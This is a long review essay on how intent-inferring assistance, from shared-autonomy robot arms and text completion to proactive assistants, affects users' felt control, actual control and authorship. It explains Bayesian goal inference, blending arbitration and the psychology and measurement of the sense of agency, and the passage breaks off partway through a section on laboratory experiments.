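# Does AI assistance that infers intent erode users' sense of control and authorship?

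## How assistance infers intent, and what felt control, actual control and authorship mean

Some computer systems estimate what a person is trying to do and then help them do it. A robot arm steers towards the object its user seems to be reaching for. A phone keyboard suggests the rest of a sentence, and an email program opens the calendar when a message mentions a meeting. Engineers call the estimating step intent inference, and it relies on partial signals such as joystick movement, brain activity, text or past choices. This help can save effort and correct mistakes, but part of the result then comes from the system. Researchers in psychology, robotics and software design have asked how this affects users' control and their sense of having it.

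### An arm and two cups

Suppose a person is using a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two cups, A on the left and B on the right. Steering such an arm by hand is hard. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) used a joystick with three axes and an arm whose hand can move and turn in six ways. Software therefore helps by estimating which cup the user wants and adding its own steering. This arrangement is usually called shared autonomy, in which a user and an automated policy (a rule that turns the current situation into a next movement) control one device together. In this example, the user wants cup A and pushes left, and the gripper closes around cup A.

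Felt control is a plain term for the sense of agency, which Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, defines as the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the outside world. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, follow earlier work in dividing it into two layers. The feeling of agency is an immediate, unreflective background sense of "I did that", which people notice mostly when something goes wrong. The judgement of agency is a person's considered answer, after the event, to the question "did I cause that?" A questionnaire can collect the judgement. To measure the feeling, psychologists often rely on intentional binding, the tendency to judge a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were.

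Actual control is how far the outcome would have differed if the user had wanted or done something else. The user may be wrong about how much they have. One successful reach for cup A cannot show whether the arm would have fetched cup B if the user had wanted that instead.

Authorship can mean being the source of a result's content or regarding that content as one's own. In the cup example, the only content is the choice of A over B, but we can still ask whether the user thought of cup A or the system suggested it.

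Each of these can change without the others changing. Suppose the software selected cup A before the user touched the joystick, and would move the arm there whatever the user did. A user who wants cup A pushes left, sees the arm go left, and cannot tell that the push made no difference. The user has high felt control but no actual control. Haggard calls such cases, in which people feel they have done something they have not, false positive errors. Didion and colleagues give the related example of gamblers who bet more when they place the bet themselves, although the odds stay the same.

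The opposite error is just as possible. If the assistance is off but the motors respond half a second late, the user causes every movement of the arm and can reach either cup, yet the arm may feel like somebody else's.

Authorship can also change while felt and actual control stay the same. Suppose a small screen suggests cup B, which the user had not thought of, and the user agrees and steers the arm there. The user could have kept the arm away from B by refusing, and the steering feels the same as always, but the idea came from the system. If the user later remembers cup B as their own idea, the two senses of authorship also differ, because the user feels like the source of the system's idea.

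### Estimating the goal

Assistance that infers intent estimates the user's goal, arbitrates between the user's command and the system's, and acts, repeating these steps many times a second.

The estimate usually starts from a list of candidate goals, here cup A and cup B, each with a probability. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each goal after a signal arrives:

P(goal | signal) = P(signal | goal) × P(goal) / P(signal)

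P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the signal, and may come from the user's past choices. P(signal | goal) is the likelihood, the chance that a user with that goal would produce this signal. Dividing by P(signal) makes the probabilities of the goals add up to one. The result becomes the prior for the next signal, so evidence accumulates as the user keeps moving.

Most of the engineering goes into the likelihood, which models how people steer. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, treat the user as roughly rational but noisy. For each candidate goal, their program works out the ideal push and measures how far the real push departs from it, weighting the error in direction at 0.7 and the error in strength at 0.3. The likelihood falls exponentially as that departure grows. A further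 parameter sets how steeply it falls, which reflects how accurately the user is assumed to steer. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, look at the whole path so far instead of the latest push. If that path would be a very inefficient way to reach cup B, cup B is probably not the goal. They also found that some users went straight for an object while others moved along one dimension at a time, and a program built around straight paths will misread the second group.

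The signal can also come from brain activity, which a brain-computer interface (BCI) turns into commands or text, or from the electrical activity of muscles. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes such signals as noisy, low in bandwidth and variable, both between people and within one person over time. When the signal is weaker, the system's estimate of intent depends more on its prior, and therefore on what the user has usually wanted before.

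Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the goals on the list. If the user wants the spoon but the list holds only two cups, the cups' probabilities still add up to one, and every push towards the spoon counts as evidence for whichever cup is nearer the spoon. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, address this problem by using a large language model to generate the candidate goals and update them as the scene changes. Once the arm has opened the oven, for example, the model may add "put food in the oven". Their system also compares the user's pushes with the movement each candidate would require, and returns full control to the user when none fits. This safeguard is important for actual control because it lets the user reach goals that the designers did not foresee and the language model did not generate.

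### Arbitrating and acting

Arbitration is the rule that combines the user's command with the system's command. Collier and colleagues give the most common version, known as blending:

a_output = α·a_robot + (1−α)·a_user

Here a_user is the movement the user commands, a_robot is the movement the software computes for the goal it has estimated, and a_output is the movement the arm makes. The assistance level α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the output comes from the system rather than the user. At α = 0 the user steers alone, which engineers call teleoperation. At α = 0.5 the two commands count equally, and at α = 1 the arm is fully autonomous and the user's command has no effect.

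The effect of α on the movement depends on its value and on whether the user and the software are aiming for the same cup, so α can't be read as the share of control that the user has given up. Suppose cup A is ahead and to the left, and cup B is equally far ahead and to the right. The software has inferred that the user wants A, but the user pushes towards B at the same speed as the software's command towards A. With α = 0.5, the sideways parts of the two commands cancel, and the hand moves straight into the gap between the cups. With α = 0.4 it drifts towards B, and with α = 0.6 it drifts towards A. As long as the software's estimate stays fixed, a small change in α around 0.5 decides which cup the user gets, while a change from 0.7 to 0.9 only makes the arm go more directly to A. If the user also wants A, both commands point the same way and α has no effect on the movement.

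The label "full autonomy" can also be misleading. In Collier and colleagues' arm, blending applies only to direction. The joystick sets the speed for most of the reach, and the arm stands still when the user lets go, so even at full autonomy (α = 1) the user can stop it before it reaches the target.

Collier and colleagues gave their participants a dial to set α. More often, α rises with the software's confidence in its estimate, a principle that Dragan and Srinivasa proposed. They call assistance timid if α stays small even when confidence is high, and aggressive if α is large even when confidence is low. Farhadi and colleagues (2026) also consider the difficulty of the surroundings. Under some assumptions about how the value of help varies, they prove that the best assistance level falls as the goal becomes less certain and rises as the task becomes more constrained. In their example, a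 user may be reaching for a large water glass or a small pill bottle. The best assistance level is low during the reach, when the goal is uncertain and precision hardly matters, and higher when the gripper has to line up with the bottle.

In the 2025 review, Farhadi and colleagues list other schemes besides blending: fixed allocation, switching control back and forth at set moments, and dividing the task. In a divided task, for example, the user positions the hand while the software turns it and sets the grip.

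Designers must also choose how the software acts on what it infers. It can pick the most probable goal and steer only towards that, as Dragan and Srinivasa do, or it can compute a movement for every candidate goal and average the movements, weighted by probability, as in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026). Either way, the user sees only the movement. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) points out that a robot may have inferred the right goal with high confidence while "the user has no way to know this", so the user keeps pushing when the arm could finish alone.

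### When the likelier goal always wins

Suppose the user wants cup A on 90% of mornings and cup B on the other 10%. The joystick signal indicates the right cup 70% of the time, whichever cup the user wants, and is wrong the rest of the time, perhaps because of a tremor. If the arm follows the signal, it fetches the right cup on 70% of mornings.

A system that infers intent weighs the signal against how often the user wants each cup. On 7% of all mornings, the user wants B and the signal points to B (0.1 × 0.7). On 27%, the user wants A but the signal wrongly points to B (0.9 × 0.3). A "B" signal therefore arrives on 34% of mornings, and the user wants B on about 21% of those (0.07/0.34), so A is still more likely. After an "A" signal, the chance that the user wants A is about 95%. A system that picks the likelier goal therefore fetches A every morning, whatever the signal, and is right 90%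 of the time.

This improves the usual measure from 70% to 90%, but a user who wants cup B never gets it. The system applied Bayes' rule correctly to accurate numbers, and as a result the joystick no longer affects the outcome.

The software could also ask the user. For example, it could fetch A after an "A" signal, but after a "B" signal ask the user what to fetch and follow the answer. The user would then have to answer a question on about one morning in three.

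| Rule | Right cup overall | When the user wants A | When the user wants B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Fetch the likelier cup | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Ask after a "B" signal | 97% | 100% | 70% |

Most real systems are more forgiving than this example because they read the joystick many times during a reach. If the readings were independent, three "B" signals in a row would raise the probability of B to about 59%, and the arm would turn. But successive readings from one hand are rarely independent. A tremor or a badly fitted joystick can push the same way for a whole reach, and a program that treats each reading as independent evidence will raise the probability of that target too quickly.

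Averaging over the goals also weakens the software's pull to the left. After one "B" signal, its command would be 79% towards A and 21% towards B, rather than aimed at A alone. At α = 0.5, a user who pushes firmly right would overcome that pull and drift towards B, whereas the all-or-nothing version would have held the hand in the middle.

The 90% figure counts all errors equally, but some do more harm than others. If cup B holds medicine, and going without it when it is wanted is more than about 3.9 times as bad as going without A when A is wanted, the better policy after a "B" signal is to fetch B. (The threshold is 27/7 because, on mornings with that signal, the user wants A 27 times for every 7 times they want B.) This policy would bring the success rate back down to 70% but serve the user better. Before the software can run, someone has to decide how heavily to weigh the rare wish for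 B, and that is a decision about the user's interests.

### Completing, proposing and acting unasked

In blending, the user has no separate moment to accept the help. The user and the software move the same arm at the same time, and the user can decline the help only by pushing against it. Other kinds of assistance divide the work differently.

When a program completes a text, the evidence is the words so far and the candidates are possible continuations. Two sentences can't be averaged the way two velocities can, so the writer takes the suggestion, edits it or keeps typing. The writer therefore arbitrates by keystroke, and the assistance level is roughly the share of the text that came from the system. Actual control can remain high because the writer can refuse any suggestion. Authorship is more in doubt, because the suggested sentence did not exist until the system produced it, whereas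 cup A was on the table before the software did anything.

A system can also propose options and wait for the user to choose. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) describes an assistant for people who scroll through a content feed without a clear aim. After about 20 items, it makes an observation, for example that 70% of the feed is about food, and offers some choices. Under its design rule, "options, not actions", nothing changes until the user clicks, and then only 20–30% of the items change in each cycle. The user can reject any option but can choose only from those the system offers.

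Some systems act without waiting for the user to click anything. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, reserve the word "proactive" for systems that anticipate needs and act without explicit instructions, such as a thermostat that learns a household's routine. They complain that people also apply the word to simple reminders and recommendations, which work quite differently. A voice assistant that turns on the lights when told to isn't acting unasked either, because the user has stated the goal, even if the machine does the rest.

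A single system can switch between these forms depending on its confidence in the inferred intent. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft program that used incoming email to estimate the probability that the reader would want to schedule something. Its text classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was in a middle range, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save when it was high.

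Horvitz derives the point at which acting beats doing nothing from four values: the worth of acting and of not acting, each when the user does and does not want the help. Setting the two expected values equal gives a threshold probability

p* = L / (L + G)

where L is the loss from acting when the help is unwelcome and G is the gain from acting when it is welcome. If an unwanted calendar window annoys the user as much as a wanted one helps, the program should act above 50%. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%. An easy way to undo the action lowers L and so justifies acting on weaker evidence. It also protects actual control, provided that the user notices the action in time to undo it.

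Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little when it usually works, as when someone who has received the right cup for weeks stops watching the robotic arm that delivers it. Automation bias means following a system's suggestion instead of looking for or weighing evidence oneself. Either can keep users from noticing a mistake and using a veto that would have worked.

### Who needs the distinction

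Someone who cannot lift a cup without the arm has no other way to get B, so the mornings when they want B may be important even if they are rare. Felt control also has practical consequences of its own. Collier and colleagues warn that people who lack it may misuse or abandon an assistive device.

Designers tend to measure things other than control. Collier and colleagues observe that work on assistive robots usually optimises task success and mental effort. The arm that always fetches A has a higher rate of task success than the arm that obeys the joystick. According to Zargham and colleagues, the standard usability scales have been validated only for systems that respond to commands, and evaluations of proactive systems often overlook the user's sense of control and consent. Even a designer who asks about felt control doesn't learn directly about the mornings when the user would have wanted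 B.

The gap between felt and actual control causes the most trouble for people who assign responsibility. Haggard notes that legal systems often assume people act voluntarily and experience agency over the outcomes they could predict. A court may also contradict what a defendant reports. Under shared control, a user's sense of agency may be a poor guide to responsibility. If the arm knocks hot tea over a visitor, a user who felt in charge may accept blame for a movement the software would have made anyway. Another user, who felt that the software was in charge, may deny responsibility for a spill they could have prevented by letting go of the joystick.

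## How the feeling of control arises and how it is measured

People can feel in control of machines they cannot influence. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, gives the example of pedestrian crossings in New York, where most of the buttons do nothing because timers control the lights. Most people who press them don't notice. Moore concludes that the brain constructs the sense of agency, and that this sense can be quite inaccurate. Psychologists disagree about how the brain constructs it, and their accounts lead to different predictions about which kinds of assistance leave users feeling in control.

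### Comparing the result with a prediction or a goal

The comparator model comes from research on how the brain controls movement. When someone reaches for a light switch, the brain sends a motor command to the arm and a copy of that command, the efference copy, to an internal model that predicts what the person will see and feel. The brain then compares this prediction with the actual feedback. The person feels in control when the two match, and the feeling weakens as the mismatch grows.

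The model explains why we can't tickle ourselves. The brain predicts the touch, and a predicted touch feels weaker. *From action intentions to action effects* (Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard, 2014) describes further support from experiments with distorted feedback. Participants moved a joystick while watching a virtual hand, and when that hand moved at an angle to their own, they more readily attributed its movement to somebody else. But Haggard points out that a perfect match leaves a difference of zero, and it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience of control.

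In *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler comparison, between the feedback and the person's goal, which they call the ideomotor model. It usually agrees with the comparator model, because people choose movements they expect to reach their goals. To tell the two models apart, the researchers needed cases in which a person moves wrongly but appears to succeed, or moves correctly but appears to fail.

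In each of two experiments, 16 participants moved a pen across a tablet in one quick stroke, aiming at a target on a screen. A cloak hid their arm, and the cursor was invisible. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but the colour was wrong after some hits and near misses. Participants used a slider from 0 (no control) to 100 (full control) to rate how responsible they felt for the colour.

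Under the comparator model, someone who missed but saw green should feel little control, because the brain would have predicted a miss from the motor command. But the ratings depended mainly on the colour. In the first experiment, the coefficient for green rather than red was 10.4, while the coefficient for true rather than false feedback was −1.9, small and in the wrong direction for the comparator model. The second experiment allowed larger misses. In its main analysis, the coefficient for true feedback rose from 0.6 for the smallest misses to 6.9 for the largest, while the coefficient for green stayed between 18 and 19. Prediction may therefore play some part when errors are large, although the size of a miss had no effect on the ratings in a separate test.

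Green also meant success, and people tend to take credit for success. Schreiner and colleagues acknowledge that this self-serving bias would produce similar results. Their participants also did not see the movement itself, whereas someone using a robot arm can watch it move to the cup and may care about the path it takes.

### Inferring the cause

People cannot observe the processes in the brain that produce their actions, so according to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory of apparent mental causation, they infer that they caused something when three conditions are met: they thought of it beforehand, the thought is consistent with what happened, and there is no other plausible cause. Wegner also argued that this inference is always mistaken, because unconscious processes produce both the thought and the action, but the three conditions can be useful even if one doesn't accept that conclusion.

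Moore cites experiments in which researchers planted a thought about an upcoming action, which gave people an illusory sense of having caused it. Schreiner and colleagues mention a case closer to everyday assistance, in which typists take credit for correct text when a computer has secretly fixed their errors and accept blame for errors it has secretly inserted. This fits Wegner's conditions well, since the typist had the words in mind, sees them on the screen and knows of nobody else who could have put them there.

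Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, argue that prediction and inference explain different things. In their account, the brain first registers automatically whether an action is one's own, which produces the feeling of agency. If the situation calls for it, the person then forms a judgement of agency from that feeling, background beliefs, the context and social norms. Moore gives an example of how the feeling and the judgement can differ. If you are alone in a room and your action has an unexpected effect, the effect may not feel like your doing, but you will probably conclude that you caused it.

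A related theory, cue integration, holds that the brain combines all these sources and gives more weight to the reliable ones. Haggard describes evidence from an experiment in which a key press sometimes produced a tone. When the tone was likely, people perceived their key press as happening later than it did, closer to the expected tone, even on trials when no tone came. When the tone was less likely, this shift appeared only if the tone sounded. People seemed to rely on prediction when it was dependable and otherwise to reconstruct the experience afterwards.

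### Finding the choice easy

In the accounts so far, the feeling of control depends largely on what happens after a person acts. Chambon and colleagues argue that it also depends on how easily the person chose the action.

In the main experiment behind this view, participants pressed a left or right key according to the direction of an arrow. Just before it appeared, another arrow pointing the same or the opposite way flashed too briefly for them to notice. Each key press produced a patch of colour, and participants later rated how much control they had felt over each colour. They reported more control over colours that followed a press in the direction of the hidden arrow. These colours were no more predictable than the others, so a better match between prediction and feedback could not explain the difference.

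A matching arrow normally speeds up the response, so participants might have felt more in control because they noticed that they were quick. Chambon and Haggard therefore changed the timing of the arrows so that a matching one made responses slower and less accurate. Participants still reported more control after a match. *Time for Action* (2020) describes a similar effect with arrows that participants could see, which is closer to how the effect might apply to suggestions on a screen.

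Chambon and colleagues call this an illusion of control, because the arrows did not change how much influence participants had over the colours. They suggest that ease of choice is still a convenient guide to control in everyday life, where people who know at once what to do can usually get the result they want.

### What the accounts predict about assistance

Suppose the user of the robot arm wants cup A, on the left, but a tremor pushes the joystick to the right. The software correctly infers the goal and steers left, and the gripper closes around cup A. The first two columns of predictions below compare how much control the user feels in this case with how much they would have felt if the software had not intervened and the arm had gone to cup B. The last column is for a case in which a screen highlights cup A just before the user chooses it. These predictions are inferences from the accounts,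 most of which psychologists did not develop with assistance in mind.

| Account | Correction the user does not notice | Correction the user notices | Hint that agrees with the user's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator model | Lower | Lower | No change |
| Ideomotor model | Higher | Higher | No change |
| Apparent mental causation | Higher | Little gain, because the software is a rival cause | Higher, if the user takes the thought as their own |
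| Two-step account | Weaker feeling, stronger judgement | Weaker feeling; judgement depends on who gets the credit | Depends on beliefs about the hint |
| Ease of choice | No change | No change | Higher |

The comparator model and Wegner's account differ most clearly over corrections that the user doesn't notice. Suppose a user means to go left but pushes right by mistake, and the system moves left. Under the comparator model, this should weaken the feeling of control, because the user's brain sent a command to push right and predicted a movement to the right. On Wegner's account, the user should still feel in control, because the result matches what they were thinking and they see no other cause. The false green in Schreiner and colleagues' experiment is close to such a correction, and felt control went up there.

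Testing corrections that users notice would distinguish Wegner's account from the ideomotor model. Schreiner and colleagues could not do this because they did not establish whether participants knew they had missed. The result would be useful to designers. If Wegner was right, a display that shows what the software is doing may lower users' felt control by pointing out a rival cause, but it could also increase their actual control by giving them the information they need to intervene.

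Haggard notes that the comparator's internal model can represent a machine as well as a limb. With practice, users might therefore learn to predict the help, and the mismatch would then disappear. This should be easier if the level of assistance is fixed than if it varies with the software's confidence.

Cue integration suggests that users will differ in which cues they rely on. According to Moore, people with schizophrenia, whose motor predictions are unreliable, base their judgements of agency more on what they see. If a tremor or paralysis has a similar effect, the people who most need assistance may also be the most likely to feel that its successes are their own.

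### Agency over decisions

In the tremor example, the user already wants cup A. Assistance can also influence what people want, but most experiments cannot detect this because, as Haggard observes, experimenters more or less tell participants what to do.

Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, proposes treating agency over decisions as a separate level, alongside agency over bodily actions and outcomes. Decision-level agency is the experience of forming one's own decisions or intentions and committing to them, even if no movement follows. Kong argues that deciding is a mental action because the brain selects, revises and withholds intentions. Kong also argues that generative AI makes the distinction urgent because it can shape decisions before people act on them. If a screen suggests cup B and the user steers there without help, only the user's agency over the decision is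 in doubt.

Kong's paper is a conceptual analysis that outlines predictions and possible experiments, so it cannot show how often the levels differ in practice. Decision-level agency will also be difficult to measure because, like felt control in general, it is an experience and can be mistaken. In the hidden-arrow experiments, an influence that people never noticed made them feel more in control. Someone whose choice came from a well-timed suggestion might likewise report that the decision was entirely their own. Researchers would need to compare such reports with what people choose without a suggestion. Those choices are evidence about authorship in the sense of where the idea came from.

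### Asking people

The simplest way to measure felt control is to ask people about it. Moore distinguishes questions about an action from questions about its result. In one experiment on the action, participants tapped a finger while wearing a glove and watched a delayed video of a gloved hand. The hand was always their own, but they believed it might be the experimenter's, and their answers switched back and forth between the two. For results, researchers typically ask people how much they caused a tone or a light, and the ratings usually fall as the delay between the action and the result grows.

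Studies word their questions differently, which makes their results harder to compare. Schreiner and colleagues asked about responsibility but labelled the scale in terms of control. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, asked participants whether they felt they were intentionally pressing a button. Mariano, Stanco and colleagues (2026), in *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, asked how much participants felt they had caused a lightbulb to light up. Answers to these last two questions could differ, because if somebody else pushes your finger onto a switch, you might reasonably say that your finger caused the light but that you did not intend it. There are also longer questionnaires, such as the Sense of Agency Scale, which covers perceived control over one's mind, body and immediate surroundings.

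Ratings have known weaknesses. *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation* (2021) lists demand effects, in which participants give the answer they think the researcher wants, and hindsight bias. Haggard adds that "Did you do that?" is a bizarre question when nobody else could have done it. This problem is smaller in studies of assistance, because the software is another possible cause.

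### Timing an action and its effect

Intentional binding is used to measure the sense of control without asking participants about it. In the clock method, which Haggard describes, a participant watches a rotating clock hand and presses a key at a moment they choose. A tone follows 250 milliseconds (ms) later. In some blocks of trials, the participant reports where the hand was when they pressed the key, and in others, where it was when the tone sounded. In baseline blocks, the key press produces no tone, or the tone sounds without a key press.

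*Priming determinist beliefs diminishes implicit (but not explicit) components of self-agency* provides typical numbers. On average, participants placed a key press 0.2 ms too early when it had no effect and 25.7 ms too late when it caused a tone. They placed the tone 58.2 ms too late when it sounded alone and 4.4 ms too early when they had caused it. The key press therefore shifted 25.9 ms towards the tone, and the tone shifted 62.6 ms towards the key press:

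binding = 25.9 + 62.6 = 88.5 ms

This figure depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the true interval was 250 ms. When participants caused the tone, their answers imply an interval of about 220 ms (250 − 25.7 − 4.4), only 30 ms shorter. But their errors in the baseline blocks would have stretched the same interval to about 308 ms (250 + 0.2 + 58.2), and binding is the 88 ms difference between 308 and 220. *The sense of agency in near and far space* (2026) warns against the common shortcut of treating the raw error as binding.

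In the other common method, interval estimation, participants estimate the delay between their action and its effect. They don't have to watch a clock, so researchers can use this method in tasks where people must look at something else, such as a robot arm. However, *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* (2024) notes that the clock method may be more reliable and can separate the shift in the perceived time of the action from the shift in the perceived time of its effect.

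### Whether binding measures agency

Psychologists adopted binding as a measure of agency because it seemed to depend on voluntary action. In early experiments, it disappeared when something else moved the participant's finger. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* (2022) argues that those comparisons had methodological flaws, and that later studies found about as much binding without any intended action. Woolford and Suzuki describe one of these studies, in which participants sat still and watched a virtual copy of their own arm press a key. The interval between the key press and the tone still seemed shorter to them. This may be because the brain judges any two events to be closer together in time if it thinks one caused the other.

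Intentional binding is also only weakly linked to the comparator model. Desantis, Hughes and Waszak (2012), in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, found that binding was the same whether or not people could predict which effect their action would have.

Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, found no significant correlation between binding and ratings of control, though we might also expect one if binding measured felt control. Ma, Hommel and Chen (2019), in *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency*, varied how consistently things had responded to participants in the past. Removing a short break between the earlier experience and the current one reversed the earlier experience's effect on ratings but not on binding.

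The feeling and the judgement of agency may be different things, in which case measures of the two need not correlate. Moore, Middleton and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency*, took a dissociation of this kind as evidence that implicit and explicit agency are separate. But this would not explain why Dewey and Knoblich found no correlation between binding and a second implicit measure, the reduced loudness of sounds that people make themselves. If both measured the feeling of agency, they should have correlated.

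### Two experiments from 2026

Mariano and colleagues tested ratings and binding together in virtual reality. Participants pressed a button to switch on a virtual lightbulb, or an experimenter pressed their finger onto it. The bulb lit up 200, 400 or 600 ms later. After each trial, participants estimated the delay and rated from 1 to 5 how much they had caused the light. The virtual hands stayed still in the first experiment, with 35 people, and moved with the participants' own hands in the second, with another 35.

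Participants in both experiments gave higher ratings when they had pressed the button themselves. Binding appeared only with the moving hands and only at the 200 ms delay. At 600 ms the effect reversed in both experiments, and the delay seemed shorter when the experimenter pressed the button. The two measures correlated only for participants' own presses at 200 ms with the moving hands.

Mariano and colleagues conclude that a responsive virtual body supports the implicit sense of agency but is not necessary for the explicit one. But the second experiment also introduced a virtual mirror and a new way of entering answers, so the moving hands may not explain the whole difference. If binding does measure the feeling of agency, their results would also mean that people lose this feeling when a light takes 400 ms to come on, even though their ratings hardly change.

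Woolford and Suzuki's experiment is closer to shared autonomy. They had 46 students use motorised arms to move a cursor onto one of two virtual buttons. A tone followed 300, 500 or 700 ms after the press, and participants estimated the delay. They worked alone, shared the cursor with another participant, or shared it with a computer. The computer picked a button at random, never switched, and pulled the participant's hand smoothly towards it.

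Participants' average rating of agency, on a scale from −3 to +3, fell from +2.57 when they worked alone to −2.24 with the computer. Their time estimates, averaged over the three delays, were about 495 ms alone and 488 ms with the computer, and the analysis found no overall difference. Woolford and Suzuki argue that binding mainly reflects sensorimotor predictability, meaning how well a person can anticipate the sensations and timing of a movement. The computer's pull was regular enough for participants to know when the button would go down, although they had not chosen it.

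Binding was more informative about felt control when two people shared the cursor. It was stronger in people who felt they had pressed the button intentionally, and these were usually the partners who led the movement. Woolford and Suzuki explain this by proposing that leaders can predict the shared movement better than followers. Binding may therefore vary with felt control when both depend on who is leading, but not when a machine leads predictably.

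The experiment has some limitations. It had no condition without an action, so it can show differences in binding between conditions but not how much binding occurred in each. Participants who shared control overestimated short delays and underestimated long ones, which suggests that they judged time less precisely. Some may also have followed the computer intentionally, which would make their presses partly voluntary.

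*The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (2014) describes an earlier study by Obhi and Hall with a different result. Binding vanished when participants worked with a computer, even on trials when they knew they had caused the tone themselves. The partner in that study pressed keys silently behind a screen, so participants could not feel what it was doing, which may have made the timing less predictable. The two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure that this explains the different results.

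### Brain recordings

Brain recordings could in principle track a user's sense of control from moment to moment without interrupting them. In *Whose mind is it anyway?*, Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on the sense of agency in cognitive augmentation, meaning wearable or similar technology that enhances abilities such as memory, attention or decision-making. None of the 434 papers they screened met their criteria, so they widened the criteria to include related fields, such as virtual reality and brain-computer interfaces, and ended up with 27 papers.

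Only two of the 27 studies used objective measures. One used intentional binding and the other used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Most of the others relied on ratings, often from a single question, or identified agency as a theme in interviews. The search covered two databases of computing and engineering research, so it may have missed relevant work in psychology.

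Villa and colleagues then tried to fill the gap by reanalysing EEG recordings from 27 people playing a card game. The experimenters had told participants that in one condition an AI system would improve their play with inaudible sounds, and that in the other it was switched off. There was no such system. Activity in the alpha band (8–12 cycles per second) and the low beta band (12–15) was slightly weaker when participants believed they were playing without help. Villa and colleagues conclude that believing in AI assistance reduced the sense of agency.

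The recordings do not establish this, because nobody asked the participants how much agency they felt, and so there is no independent evidence that agency changed. Alpha activity also varies with attention, mental effort and tiredness, as Villa and colleagues acknowledge, and the difference between winning and losing cards was about ten times as large as the difference between the assistance conditions. The direction of any change is also uncertain. One of the studies they cite found that a stronger sense of agency goes with more alpha and beta activity, which would mean that their participants felt more agency when they believed the AI was assisting them.

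An imaging study that Chambon and colleagues describe had a better design. The researchers scanned people's brains during the hidden-arrow task and also collected ratings of control, so they could check whether brain activity was related to the ratings. When the hidden arrow conflicted with the response, more activity in the angular gyrus, a region towards the back of the brain, was associated with lower ratings.

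### What each measure can support

Ratings are the best available evidence for the judgement of agency. They can support claims about how users experience a system and whether one version leaves them feeling more in control than another, as long as the question's wording stays the same. But a higher rating may partly reflect a better result, so a study of assistance should also compare ratings from equally successful trials.

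Binding can support claims about how people perceive the timing of an action and its effect, relative to a suitable baseline. It cannot show on its own that an assistive system preserves felt control, because a predictable machine can leave time estimates unchanged while users report almost no agency. Binding may also change with experience for reasons unrelated to felt control. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (2025) reports that it declines as people learn, although better performance generally goes with higher ratings of agency. A study that uses binding should therefore keep predictability and practice constant and also collect agency ratings.

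EEG can show that the brain responds differently to two conditions. To call that difference a change in agency, researchers need to show that it varies with how much control people report and does not simply reflect attention or success at the task.

Villa and colleagues call binding and EEG objective because neither relies on introspection, but both measure the user's response rather than their influence on the machine. In Woolford and Suzuki's experiment, the computer selected the button before the participant moved. The researchers knew this because they had written the program, and they could not have established it from ratings, time estimates or brain recordings.

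## Laboratory experiments on computer-assisted movement

In experiments on assisted movement, researchers program the computer's contribution, so they know how much influence each participant had and can compare it with how much control the participant felt. The results seem to conflict. In some experiments, people felt less in control as the computer did more, but in others they felt more in control while the computer ignored or altered much of what they did.

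### Experiments in which felt control fell

Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, asked participants to hit targets on a screen with a mouse as quickly and accurately as they could. Coyle (2013), in *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research*, explains that the software made the targets easier to hit by giving them a kind of gravity. The help had four levels, from none to a very strong and obvious pull. Hitting a target caused a beep after a random interval, and the researchers used participants' estimates of that interval to measure intentional binding.

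Participants still showed binding with mild help, but there was a significant loss of binding at the medium and high levels, even though the computer was helping them hit the target they wanted. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a review that Coyle co-wrote, adds that participants were aware that the level of help varied. Coyle suggests that there may be a "sweet spot" at which a computer improves speed or accuracy without much harm to the sense of agency, but calls for replication.

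The mouse experiment relied on binding, which can change for reasons other than a change in the sense of control. In another experiment from the same paper, 19 people caused a beep either by pressing a key or by tapping their own arm. Binding was about 43 ms with the key and 109 ms with the arm, although the beep always came 250 ms after the action. Coyle concludes that people feel more control when they tap their skin, but the extra sensation of touch may have affected their sense of time without affecting their sense of control.

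Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, collected ratings as well as time estimates. Their 13 participants came from a French aerospace laboratory but had no particular expertise in flying. They watched an aircraft follow its route on a simulator until another aircraft got in the way. Avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. Participants did all three in one block of trials. In the other blocks, the computer chose the heading, chose and entered it, or did everything while the participant watched. A message appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms after the command was engaged, reporting whether the manoeuvre had worked.

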